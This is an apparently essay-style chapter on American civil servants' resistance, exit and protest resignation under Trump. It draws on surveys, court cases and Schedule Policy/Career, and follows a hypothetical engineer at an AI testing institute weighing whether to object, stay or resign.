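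Shortly after the 2016 election, Jennifer Nou, in *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, listed tactics that American civil servants have used to resist. Some are hard to detect. Agriculture Department staff who disliked Ronald Reagan's cuts to food stamps did what he technically required but would not argue for his policies. Other tactics are open, such as suing the agency, as immigration agents did over Barack Obama's instructions on undocumented immigrants. Working harder can also be a form of resistance. Under George W. Bush, career staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) openly helped compile more than 600 pages on legal ways to regulate greenhouse gases, which the agency published with a preface by its sceptical head.

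Delay is harder to classify. Suppose the CAISI engineer says that checking the new guidance will take three months, and it does. She is being careful if the work needs that long, but she is resisting in secret if she could finish in three weeks and spreads it out. A superior who knows only the date she finished cannot tell which she did.

### How common it is

*Walking the Moral Tightrope* (2023), by the sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan, draws on 127 interviews with federal civil servants during Trump's first term, held in three rounds in 2017, 2018 and the winter before the pandemic. In Grossmann's *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, Kucinskas said she had spoken to 66 serving officials and contractors and 11 former employees. Many worked at the EPA or the State Department, where she expected the most conflict. To find interviewees, her teams collected 391 surveys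 at marches for science and the climate, but only 12 came from civil servants willing to be interviewed, and 7 of those gave interviews. She found most of the others through professional contacts and earlier interviewees.

Most of these officials disliked the administration's conduct but tried to comply. They felt bound by the Constitution, their agency's mission, their profession and the elected president, and looked for ways to honour several of these obligations at once. Few said they had deliberately slowed work down, because doing so went against their idea of public service. Kucinskas counted only about five people who resisted overtly. One, a lawyer, said an appointee's plan was illegal and refused to sign a document that someone had edited to reverse her meaning. She felt able to do this because a more senior Republican appointee protected her.

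One of the milder tactics was to rename projects. Staff who could no longer write "climate change" might describe the same project as "environmental mitigation." Some considered this resistance, while others said they did it for every new administration.

Leaving was much more common than open defiance. One-fifth of the original interviewees had left by the end of the fieldwork, and Kucinskas and Zylan's *Civil servant exodus* puts the eventual figure at over a quarter. About 80 per cent said that their own values, the standards of their job and their leaders' expectations did not align. Leiden University's *Interviews with over 100 civil servants under Trump reveal worrying picture* (2025) reports that about half led "split lives", complying at work and acting on their convictions outside work by protesting, volunteering or writing.

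The study found that open defiance was rare, and this is probably a real finding, because no Republicans agreed to take part and people recruited at protests should be more inclined to resist than the average official. The study is weaker evidence about secret resistance. A few interviewees admitted giving unclassified information to journalists, but others may have hidden leaks from the sociologist as well as from their superiors. Some interviewees had heard that the government was checking employees' phones.

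Surveys can give people more privacy. For *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (2021), Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues invited 26,616 Brazilian federal officials to take a survey in 2017. The president, Michel Temer, had replaced an elected leader after her impeachment, and a recording had recently emerged that appeared to show him engaging in bribery. About 15 per cent of the officials replied, and about 1,700 completed the main questions. Respondents were asked to imagine being convinced that a policy their managers insisted on would seriously harm society.

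| What the official would do "often" or "always" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately persuade colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit if she had to carry it out | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

About 12 per cent said they would often use all four hidden tactics. These figures probably overstate what officials do, because the question left no doubt that the policy was harmful and answering it had no consequences for respondents.

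Brazilian respondents who were closely supervised, or who thought they could easily lose their jobs, were less willing to sabotage a policy but about as willing as others to object or quit. This is fairly good evidence that weaker job protection would reduce obstruction. But an American experiment by Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander, which varied the details of hypothetical policies, found that the threat of retribution had no significant effect, though only 3.7 per cent of the officials contacted responded. Schuster and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Brazilians have fewer good jobs outside government. If so, the threat of dismissal would do little to deter an AI engineer, who has good options elsewhere.

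### Who authorised the official to obstruct

Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, describes two opposed accounts of the civil service, one as an unaccountable "deep state" and the other as a benevolent check on an overpowerful president. Resisters have come from both political sides, so anyone who defends environmental staff for resisting Reagan but condemns immigration agents for resisting Obama needs a reason for treating them differently.

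Secrecy strengthens the democratic objection to obstruction, because voters cannot see what the official did. *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2025) models officials who dislike a reform and can make public services worse so that voters blame the politician. In the model, officials are most likely to do this when voters are torn between the reform and the status quo.

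Hidden sabotage by staff misleads voters about whether a reform is good. Suppose a voter thinks a reform is equally likely to be good or bad, and that poor service follows a good reform 20 per cent of the time and a bad one 70 per cent of the time. If service is poor, she can be 0.7 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 78 per cent, sure that the reform was bad. Now suppose that staff ruin half of the cases in which service would have been good. Poor service then follows a good reform 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 85 per cent of the time. A voter who knows about the sabotage can be only 59 per cent sure that the reform was bad, but one who doesn't know will still be 78 per cent sure and will blame the government for what its staff did.

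The argument for resisting is strongest when an order is illegal. According to *Civil Servant Suits*, federal employees have a legal right to resist unlawful orders, though they seldom use it. If courts heard more of their lawsuits, judges could review almost any executive order that needs civil servants to carry it out. That would greatly enlarge the courts' role, but an official who sued would at least have to argue her case openly and could lose.

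Orders that are lawful but reckless are more difficult. In a 2019 article, Nou considered when civil servants may openly defy their superiors. Michael Herz summarised her conditions in a review for Jotwell:

- Appointees have stopped listening to career staff, so that expertise no longer reaches the people making decisions.
- The official has tried every internal remedy that was not futile.
- She keeps to matters she knows about and to the norms of her profession.
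- She accepts the legal consequences.
- Her superiors have clearly violated a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality.

Herz thought the last condition too narrow, because a violation can be clear but trivial, and suggested that the defiance should also be proportionate. Nou concluded that disobedience is often hard to justify in practice, according to the abstract in Notice & Comment's *Herz on Nou on Bureaucratic Resistance*. A CAISI tester who openly refused to delete a dangerous result from a report, and accepted dismissal, might meet all five conditions. She would have a much poorer case if her superiors heard her out and then lawfully chose weaker tests. Secret resistance fails the fourth condition, since officials usually hide it to avoid the consequences.

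Defenders of hidden resistance can answer that open dissent may be useless or dangerous. Kucinskas and Zylan found that even using established complaint procedures became riskier under Trump. An official who knows her superiors are hiding a danger may have no safe way to report it.

O'Leary's study of four scientists in Nevada shows how a secret campaign can still leave the decision to legislators and voters. Three of the scientists worked for the US Interior Department and one for the state. They campaigned behind their superiors' backs for a law to give water to the state's wetlands. Congress passed it although their superiors had testified against it, and Nevada's voters also approved the plan in a referendum. Congress and the voters could have rejected the idea, a chance they don't get when an official secretly stalls a policy.

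By this reasoning, the engineer would have a better defence for telling a congressional committee about a hidden test result than for sabotaging the guidance. Giving the result to a newspaper would be harder to justify if the result described how to get a model to help with a weapon.

### The anonymous article

On 5 September 2018 The New York Times published *I am part of the resistance inside the Trump administration*, by an unnamed senior official. The official wrote that people throughout the administration were frustrating parts of Trump's agenda, and that some in the cabinet had discussed removing him under the 25th Amendment. Axios' *Trump staffer trashes president in anonymous NYT op-ed* (2018) quotes the official's claim that this resistance was the work of "the steady state", not the "deep state". Another official told Axios there were "dozens and dozens of us", according to GZERO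 Media's *A mutiny in Washington*. Trump's defenders replied that he had won the election and that the article proved him right about conspirators in the government.

The article warned voters but described few decisions they could check. It also gave Trump a reason to look for people who were disobeying him. An official had more reason to keep quiet if she wanted to restrain him, and to give her name and details if she wanted to inform the public.

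Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security, said in October 2020 that he was the author (Axios' *"Anonymous" senior Trump official revealed as ex-DHS chief of staff Miles Taylor* (2020)). He had been a political appointee.

### What the resistance caused

James Sherk argues for Schedule F on the assumption that career staff frustrated Trump. Kucinskas, who heard him make this argument at a forum, thought he greatly exaggerated the resistance, because she had looked for it in the most likely places and found little.

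Hidden resistance probably explains only a small part of the effort to weaken job protection. Trump was already complaining about the "deep state" during his first campaign, as Kucinskas notes in *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (Blog of the APA). In May 2018, more than three months before the anonymous article, he signed an order to make it easier to dismiss federal staff. He ordered Schedule F a week before Taylor identified himself as the article's author. The article gave supporters of these changes a confession to quote. But Taylor was an appointee without job protection, so his conduct was a reason to choose appointees more carefully and a poor reason to make career staff easier to dismiss. Some of Kucinskas's interviewees, who knew who had attended the meetings, also believed that appointees were responsible for leaks.

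The link between the article and what later happened to Taylor is much clearer. On 9 April 2025 Trump signed the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods* (2025). It accused Taylor of stoking dissension with reports of a "resistance" and of illegally publishing classified conversations in a book, conduct it said could be called treasonous. It suspended any security clearance he held. It also told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review what he had done in government, though Good Morning America's *Trump directs DOJ to investigate 2 officials from his first term* (2025) described this as an order to the Justice Department to investigate.

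Taylor complained to the inspectors general of both departments, and the White House called him a "bad-faith actor" (Marshall Independent, *People in the News*, 2025). In his letter, quoted by Law & Crime, he argued that the memorandum identified no specific wrongdoing and punished him for criticising the president. The memorandum does accuse him of publishing classified material, but it does not identify which conversations were classified.

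Trump would probably have pursued some of his critics even if nobody had resisted him in secret. The other former official he targeted that day was Christopher Krebs, who had openly contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration*, by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, listed 40 cases of alleged retaliation by late November 2026, most of which had failed. It includes Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who testified publicly about the attack on the Capitol. A grand jury declined to indict her in October 2026. Neither her case nor *Rosenzweig v. Blanche* (2026) involved secretly obstructing a policy. In *Rosenzweig*, a former prosecutor alleges that the Justice Department dismissed him three hours after a commentator drew attention to a blog he had written before he joined the government.

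### What suspicion costs open dissenters

A senior EPA official told Kucinskas and Zylan that anyone who raised a question was "thought to be leaking as well". When she questioned a request it was her job to assess, her superiors accused her of raising ethics questions frivolously. They later took away some of her authority and had someone else sign the documents. A manager in international affairs stopped arguing with an appointee about human rights because colleagues who did so ended up on the appointee's "bad list".

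One interviewee said this suspicion made little sense, because if he had wanted to leak something, he would have done so instead of warning his superiors that they were making a mistake. The Brazilian survey partly supports him. Of the officials willing to use at least one hidden tactic often, 73.7 per cent would often object to management, compared with 64.3 per cent of all respondents. An official who often objects is therefore only about 15 per cent more likely than the average official to be willing to use a hidden tactic often (73.7 / 64.3 ≈ 1.15). A manager who treats every objector as a saboteur will mostly punish officials for doing their jobs.

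In the game described earlier, suspicion raises c, the amount a person loses by objecting. The engineer with a decent alternative, worth 0.4, objected when c was 0.3 because she expected to win and get 0.7. If suspicion raises c to 0.7, winning gives her only 0.3, so she leaves without objecting.

O'Leary predicted in the University of Kansas's *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017) that suppressing professionals would lead to more leaks and covert resistance. Kucinskas's interviews suggest professionals more often became passive. One official still wanted to support Trump's appointees, but received contradictory instructions and had seen colleagues punished for mistakes. He decided it was safer to do only what was necessary and avoid new projects. His caution would have looked much like a deliberate slowdown to an appointee who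 already suspected obstruction.

One person's resistance can also harm other people. The 2025 memorandum suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania, pending a government review. If a tester at CAISI leaked a company's confidential results, the company might stop sharing unreleased models, and her colleagues would have less to test. She would need to consider that effect on their work before leaking anything.

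## Whether career officials can still speak up without losing their jobs

Officials suspected of disloyalty can still object if their superiors cannot easily dismiss them. American law gave most career officials this protection for several decades. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has removed it for some and weakened it for others, and unions have asked the courts to restore it.

### What protected officials before 2025

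The Pendleton Act of 1883 made the government hire many of its staff by examination instead of rewarding party supporters, but managers could still dismiss them for almost any reason. In 1912 Congress required managers to give written reasons and to dismiss staff only for a cause that would "promote the efficiency of the service". Veterans gained the right to appeal to an outside body in 1944, and most other staff gained it in the 1970s. This history comes from *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule in which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argued for making dismissal easier again.

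A 1978 law set up the system that Trump inherited. As the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, an agency normally had to give a career official notice before dismissing her, and she could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that works much like a court. A separate watchdog, the Office of Special Counsel, investigated retaliation against whistleblowers.

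Whistleblower law covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and substantial, specific dangers to public safety, among other things. A CAISI tester who reported that her superiors had hidden evidence about a dangerous virus would have had a good claim to whistleblower protection. If she had told them that four tests were too few, she would have had to rely on the general rule against dismissal without cause.

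That rule did not protect everyone. Staff on probation could seldom appeal, which is why the government could threaten to fire most of the AI Safety Institute's staff in February 2025. The law also excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", an exclusion that earlier presidents had used mostly for political appointees.

### Schedule F and its return

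In October 2020 Trump ordered agencies to identify career posts that fitted the excluded description so that he could move them into a new category, Schedule F. It might have covered hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Government Accountability Office report cited in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* (2026). Few agencies had submitted lists when Joe Biden revoked the order in early 2021. In April 2024 Biden's personnel office added a rule that let anyone moved into such a category against their will appeal to the board.

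Trump restored the order on his first day back in office and renamed the category Schedule Policy/Career. OPM issued a final rule in February 2026 that cancelled Biden's rule. By then, agencies had suggested about 50,000 posts for the category, or 2 per cent of the workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*.

On 3 June 2026 Trump moved a much smaller group, about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions. The law professor Nick Bednar analysed the 229-page list in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) and found that about 97 per cent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. The Office of Management and Budget listed 137 positions for a workforce of 518, while the Agriculture Department listed 81 for a workforce of over 74,000. Many of the people affected manage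 budgets, staff or procurement, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also listed epidemiologists and physicians.

| | Most career staff | Staff in Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| How the government hires them | On merit | On merit |
| Notice before dismissal | Yes | Not required |
| Appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes | No |
| Who handles complaints of retaliation | The Office of Special Counsel | Their own agency |

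The government still mainly argues, as James Sherk did, that career staff should not be able to frustrate an elected president. The White House order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, also cites surveys of managers. Barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could remove one for seriously poor performance. Two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed underperforming managers.

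These figures are fairly good evidence that managers find it hard to dismiss people, but not that staff often resist policy. Kucinskas and Zylan seldom saw such resistance. The case for making incompetent managers easier to dismiss is therefore stronger than the case that many civil servants sabotage policy.

OPM also argues that at-will dismissal does not have to bring back political patronage. The reformers of 1883 kept at-will dismissal because they thought a party had little reason to dismiss staff if it could not give the vacancies to its supporters. The new category keeps merit hiring, and the administration has promised to decide on removals "without regard to political affiliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers ‘at-will’ employees*.

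This addresses the worry about patronage better than the worry that officials will be afraid to speak up. A manager can dismiss an official for objecting and hire an excellent replacement by examination, and the dismissal can still teach everyone else to keep quiet. OPM had also begun asking job applicants to pick one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. In September 2026 a judge found that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it for most federal jobs, according to AFGE (2026), a federal employees' union that brought the case.

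In principle, an official in the new category can still disagree. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) says it wants to remove people who intentionally subvert the president's directives, and it requires agencies to adopt policies against retaliation. But it leaves the agencies to enforce those policies (OPM, 2026). If an official says she gave honest advice and the head of her agency says she was obstructing, that same agency decides who is right.

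### What the courts have decided

Several unions and advocacy groups have sued over Schedule Policy/Career, but by early December 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on whether it is lawful. Much of the dispute concerns the words "policy-making" and "policy-advocating" in the 1978 law, which excludes such posts from job protections. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote the exclusion for political appointees and never meant it to strip career staff of protection. The government replies that the law describes a post's character and does not limit the exclusion to political posts. It adds that Congress kept the exclusion in 1990, when it gave most other staff outside the competitive service a right of appeal.

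The outcome matters to many more people than the 8,000. The administration's guidance counted "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals as work that could qualify. The CAISI engineer would meet that standard just by opening the draft guidance on testing. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior posts because they are easiest to defend, and that it will add others if it wins. Officials told reporters that they had no immediate plans to add more but that Trump could change his mind.

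Career staff can also argue that a job protected against dismissal is a kind of property, which the government may not take away without notice and a hearing. Bednar considers this a serious claim but expects the Supreme Court to be less sympathetic than the lower courts.

The administration has also dismissed career staff without using the new category, by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. The people affected include immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. The challenges have gone fairly well for the staff so far:

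- In June 2026 the full federal appeals court that hears most civil service cases agreed to consider these dismissals, a step such courts usually reserve for their most important cases (Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).
- In October a trial judge in New York, Jesse Furman, ruled that they violated both the separation of powers and civil service law. He wrote that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", as Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported.
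- In early December another judge allowed an immigration judge's case to go ahead, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*.

If the higher courts accept the Article II argument, Schedule Policy/Career will matter much less, because the president will be able to dismiss many career officials without it.

Even officials who keep their right of appeal may find it less useful than it was. In May 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the government against immigration judges who wanted to go to an ordinary court to challenge limits on their public speeches, rather than use the complaint system that the Merit Systems Protection Board oversees. A lower court had questioned whether that system still worked as Congress intended, because Trump had dismissed some of the system's top officials, according to an Associated Press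 report in Newsday (2026).

Winning in court can also take too long to save a job. In September 2025, a judge ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed the dismissal of thousands of recently hired staff that February, but he did not order agencies to take them back (Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025)). He told agencies to correct personnel records that had blamed the employees' performance. The government appealed, and more than a year later the appeals court had still not ruled. An AI specialist could hardly have waited that long without taking another job, so the ruling would have corrected her record but not brought her back to the work.

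### The offer of paid resignation

The government also made it easier to leave. On 28 January 2025 OPM emailed federal staff an offer, known as "Fork in the Road" after its subject line. Staff could resign and keep their pay until the end of September, in most cases without working. The deadline was 6 February, but a court case delayed it to 12 February. Agencies made further offers that spring.

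AFGE and two other unions argued that the government had promised money Congress had not approved and made people decide without reliable information. A judge dismissed their case without deciding whether the offer was lawful, and their appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

Kucinskas and Zylan report that 154,000 people accepted, about three times the roughly 50,000 they count as dismissed or targeted for layoffs. FindLaw (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands have left since January 2025, including retirements and other resignations. A precise official total is harder to obtain. Government Executive reported that OPM took workforce data off its website in December 2026 while it checked whether two public dashboards had revealed more than it intended. Government Executive also cited a union-led survey estimating that the diplomatic workforce had shrunk by about 25 per cent.

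None of these totals measures how many people left because they disagreed with the government. The offer was worth most to staff who were about to retire or already had another job, since they received months of pay for leaving as planned. It also appealed to probationary staff who expected to lose their jobs. AI engineers were on probation and had other jobs to go to, so they had unusually good reasons to accept, whatever they thought of the president.

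Such an offer can remove critics without singling them out, as the game described earlier shows. The engineer objected because objecting was worth 0.7 to her and leaving only 0.4. If paid leave adds 0.35 to the value of leaving, it rises to 0.75, and she leaves without saying anything.

For a colleague with poor prospects, the same offer could have the opposite effect. Leaving was worth −0.2 to her, so the government could ignore her, knowing she would stay. Paid leave raises that value to 0.15, which makes her threat to leave believable. If the government needs her, she can object and win. But this works only if the offer is still open when her superiors reply. With nine days to decide, she had to accept before she knew whether they would listen.

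### Who leaves after an election

Political scientists have better evidence about why senior officials leave, though it comes from Trump's first term. In *Executive Control and Turnover in the Senior Executive Service*, Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker studied career members of the top tier of the civil service. About 1,000 of them had answered a survey in late 2014 that asked about their political views and influence over policy. The researchers used personnel records to see who left each month from March 2015 to July 2017.

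Kathleen Doherty reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that liberal executives left at a rate of 11 to 12 per cent in Trump's first six months, compared with about 4 per cent for conservatives, after allowing for differences such as eligibility to retire. Executives left at higher rates before the election, but their politics made no detectable difference.

The timing of the survey makes this fairly convincing. The executives described their views two years before the election, so they could not have adjusted their answers to explain a later resignation. Ideology also began to matter only after the election, so liberals were not already more likely to leave than their colleagues.

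Nearly 8 per cent of the executives left in those six months. Doherty compares this with research by Bolton, Lewis and de Figueiredo, who found that about 9.6 per cent left in the whole first year under the previous four presidents, so Trump's first election seems to have caused an unusually large loss of senior staff. Almost nine in ten of the liberal executives stayed, but we cannot tell from the records whether they were speaking up.

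The evidence on rank is weaker. Doherty and colleagues expected a new administration to concentrate on people in "choke points", posts whose holders must sign off on important decisions or can set an agency's priorities, but they found only suggestive evidence that these people were more likely to leave. They also could not directly observe why anyone left, so they could not distinguish executives whose superiors had pushed them out from those who left because they expected to be pushed out.

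Views on AI safety follow party lines less closely than views on the environment do. A conservative engineer who worries about losing control of AI could be as much at odds with her superiors as a liberal at the Environmental Protection Agency, but a study like this would count her as the president's ally.

### Removal without dismissal

Superiors who cannot dismiss an official can often make her job pointless. Richard Nixon's aide Fred Malek circulated a manual on how to do this within civil service rules. It suggested asking an official bluntly to move on, or giving her a project that required constant travel or a move to a new city. Appointees could also reorganise an office around her, or set up a parallel process so that decisions no longer reached her.

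Democratic appointees did similar things. James Goddard, who ran the Food and Drug Administration under Lyndon Johnson, described using transfers and reorganisations to sideline troublesome staff. In Trump's first term, a scientist at the Interior Department said his superiors had moved him from climate adaptation work to an accounting office. Ryan Zinke, the Interior secretary, told Congress that he used reassignments to encourage people to leave.

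The same methods are still in use. In 2026 the Agriculture Department tried to move Washington staff to regional offices, and AFGE and other groups sued. By early October a judge had temporarily barred the department from punishing employees who refused to go. A thousand-mile move forces out employees who cannot leave their families, though the government may also have good reasons for moving staff closer to farms and forests.

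Legal protection is weakest against the mildest forms of sidelining. An official can appeal a dismissal, a demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days, but she usually cannot appeal being left out of meetings. If she thinks her superiors changed her duties to punish whistleblowing, she can complain to the Special Counsel, but she then has to show that this was their reason, and managers can nearly always give another.

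Sidelining also weakens the case for staying. If the CAISI engineer's superiors move her to procurement, someone else drafts the guidance and she can no longer save any of the tests. The harm she prevents, *a* in the earlier formula, falls to zero, though she keeps her salary and title. She might reasonably wait a few months if she expects the policy to change, as it did after Mythos. Otherwise she can no longer do the work she stayed for, and can leave without giving up any influence.

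### When staying means keeping quiet

Federal staff have become much less confident that they can report wrongdoing safely. OPM cancelled its annual staff survey in 2025, so the Partnership for Public Service, a non-partisan group, ran its own. Only 22.5 per cent of respondents were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retribution, compared with 71.9 per cent in the official 2024 survey, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026).

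MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that 11,083 people answered and warns that the two surveys are not directly comparable. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond. But for that alone to explain the drop in confidence, staff who felt unsafe would have to have been nearly nine times as likely to respond as those who felt safe. A bias that large is implausible, so confidence probably fell a good deal, though perhaps by less than the difference between the surveys.

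This fear can silence an official who stayed in order to object. Suppose the engineer thinks an objection has a 30 per cent chance of saving four tests, or 1.2 tests on average. She also hopes to save eight more over the next few years if she keeps her job. She should object if her chance of losing the job by doing so is below 15 per cent, the point at which she would also risk 1.2 tests. At 5 per cent she risks only 0.4 of a test, but at 25 per cent she risks two and does better to keep quiet.

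The more good she expects to do later, the smaller the risk of dismissal needed to keep her quiet. If she hoped to save 20 tests instead of eight, a 6 per cent risk would be enough. This is Thomson's effectiveness trap with the threat of dismissal added. She could easily miss a mistake in this reasoning. If she can save the later tests only by objecting, and each objection carries the same risk, she will keep quiet then too. She will never save the eight tests, so they should not count as a reason to stay.

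An official who stops speaking up may still have a reason to stay if much of her work does not depend on winning arguments. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw and records it accurately is useful even if she never criticises a policy. An adviser whose main task is to tell the president's staff that they are wrong has much less to offer once she stops.

The engineer's own protection may matter less than her manager's. Few of the 8,000 reclassified employees are likely to be ordinary testers, because nearly all the posts are senior. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is among the five departments with the most listed positions, though it is unclear how many, if any, are at CAISI. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that the reclassified employees across government include senior staff who oversee artificial intelligence, but many of them probably manage their agencies' own computer systems.

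An engineer with full protection could therefore tell her manager that the new guidance is dangerous and face no penalty. Her manager, if he is on the list, would have to decide whether to repeat the warning to political appointees who can dismiss him without notice. If he softens it or leaves it out, the people making the decision never hear her objection. Before she counts on her influence, she should find out who passes her advice on and how easily they could lose their jobs.

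## What public resignations achieve

An official whose manager is too frightened to pass on their warnings can still resign and tell the public why. Some officials do this to try to stop a policy, while others only want no part in it.

Clark read the letters and articles in which officials explained why they had left during Trump's first term. David Rank, the senior American diplomat in Beijing, resigned to avoid having to formally notify China that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement. Chuck Park, a foreign service officer, wanted to dissociate himself from policies such as separating migrant children from their parents, though he seems to have had no role in those policies. Walter Shaub, who ran the Office of Government Ethics, expected to be freer to push for reform from outside.

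Rank and Park had achieved their aims by the day they left, but an official who wants to warn the public or change a decision depends on how other people react. Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) argues that two New York prosecutors, Danielle Sassoon and Hagan Scotten, could have refused quietly if they had cared only about their own integrity, so publishing their reasons was probably also an attempt to blow the whistle.

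### How many officials protest, and what happens to them

The best-known study of American resignations is *Resignation in Protest*, a 1975 book by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck. They searched for public criticism by senior officials who had resigned since 1900, from six months before each departure to two years after. They counted a resignation as a protest if the criticism was reasonably loud and clear and the official had put his name to it. Shapiro (1976) reports their main results in *Book Review*.

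| | Left in protest | Left quietly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American resignations | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Americans who later returned to government | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Americans who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| Share of British resignations | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Britons who regained an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

The American percentages are consistent with 34 protesters among about 390 resignations. If those were the numbers, four protesters returned to government, and only one regained his former rank. The group is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why so few did. If each protester had the same one-in-five chance as the quiet leavers of regaining their rank, the probability that no more than one would do so is about 1 in 200.

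Shapiro doubted that protesting had ended these careers. Some protesters may have lost their chance at another post when the other party won an election, and others may have been too disillusioned to want one. He also thought the British comparison nearly meaningless. The British figures describe ministers, who keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, not civil servants such as Elizabeth Wilmshurst.

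Weisband and Franck wanted the public to reward dissenters, and proposed a constitutional amendment under which cabinet members would keep seats in Congress. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, drew the opposite lesson from their findings. Because the culture punishes protest, he advised officials to argue in private and, if they had to resign, to give a bland excuse.

Clark found more than a hundred principled resignations in Trump's first term. Only 55 of these officials worked for the government full-time: 21 civil servants, 7 people appointed under Barack Obama and 27 appointed under Trump. Another 87 held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards, and gave up much less. The 23 Trump appointees who resigned after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 also gave up little, because only two weeks of the term remained. If all 23 worked full-time, only four full-time Trump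 appointees had resigned on principle earlier in the term.

Protest seems to have become more common since then. In *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, the Washington watchdog group CREW counted 72 officials who had publicly resigned in the first months of Trump's second term after superiors asked them to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. That is more than Clark's four-year total for full-time officials, although CREW used a narrower definition. CREW calls this level unprecedented, but Clark knew of no count for any administration before Trump's, so nobody can say how far it exceeds earlier levels.

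### Resignation as a signal

A public resignation gives outsiders evidence about what an official saw, which they often cannot see for themselves. How much they should infer from it depends on who she was and what she gave up by leaving.

As an invented example, suppose a member of Congress thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an agency is hiding something serious.

| Who resigns in protest | Chance she resigns if the agency is hiding something | Chance she resigns if it is not | The member's new estimate |
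|---|---|---|---|
| A known opponent of the president | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| A loyalist with two weeks left in her job | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| A loyalist who gives up a career | 10% | 1% | 71% |

An example with 1,000 such agencies, 200 of them hiding something, shows where the last column comes from. The opponent resigns from 120 of those 200 and from 320 of the other 800, so 120 of her 440 resignations, or 27 per cent, are from agencies that are hiding something. The loyalist who gives up a career resigns from 20 of the 200 and 8 of the 800, so 20 of those 28 resignations, or 71 per cent, are from agencies that are hiding something.

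The member learns little from the opponent's resignation because the opponent might well have left anyway. The loyalist's resignation is stronger evidence that something is wrong, because she almost never resigns otherwise. But she seldom resigns even when something is wrong, so the member should not be reassured if she stays. Her staying would lower the member's estimate of the chance that something is wrong only from 20 per cent to about 19.

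People may discount an AI safety specialist's resignation for two reasons. If she has warned about AI for years, they will treat her as a known opponent, and if she leaves for a company that pays several times her salary, they may think she wanted the money. She could make her exit more convincing by going to a non-profit or by waiting some months before taking an industry job. She could also rely less on the signal her resignation sends and more on evidence. If she writes in her resignation letter which test her superiors cancelled, and on what date, a congressional committee can check her account whatever her motives were.

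Governments have an interest in weakening the signal a public resignation sends. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), which draws on interviews with civil servants who resigned, notes that critics often call such people "no-hopers" or accuse them of political motives. Either accusation makes the resignation seem less significant, since a no-hoper gives up little and a partisan would have left anyway. The people interviewed had distinguished records, and none had previously taken part in overt political activity.

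An official who resigns without explanation can also send a signal if people know her well enough. Nora Dannehy was the top aide to John Durham, a prosecutor whom Attorney General William Barr had assigned to examine the origins of the Russia investigation. She resigned without explanation in 2020, when Barr was pressing Durham to report before the election. *Political Resignations* (Abramson, 2021) argues that her timing made her reasons plain and kept Barr from using the inquiry politically. No report appeared before the election, but Durham might not have finished one in time anyway.

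### Whether the public listens

Experiments on public opinion have mostly tested the effect of prominent people's statements rather than their resignations. Howell and Kriner (2007) compared more than 5,000 congressional speeches about the Iraq War with trends in public support for it, and ran three survey experiments. Appeals influenced opinion most when they came from a like-minded source or plainly conflicted with the speaker's own interests. A loyalist who gives up a career meets both conditions, at least for the president's supporters.

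In other experiments, researchers told some respondents what senior military officers thought of using force abroad. In one, published by the think tank CNAS (2013), officers' opposition lowered support by 7 percentage points, while their endorsement raised it by only 3. Republicans responded most. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) drew on nearly 12,000 interviews and concluded that officers could "nudge" opinion under certain conditions.

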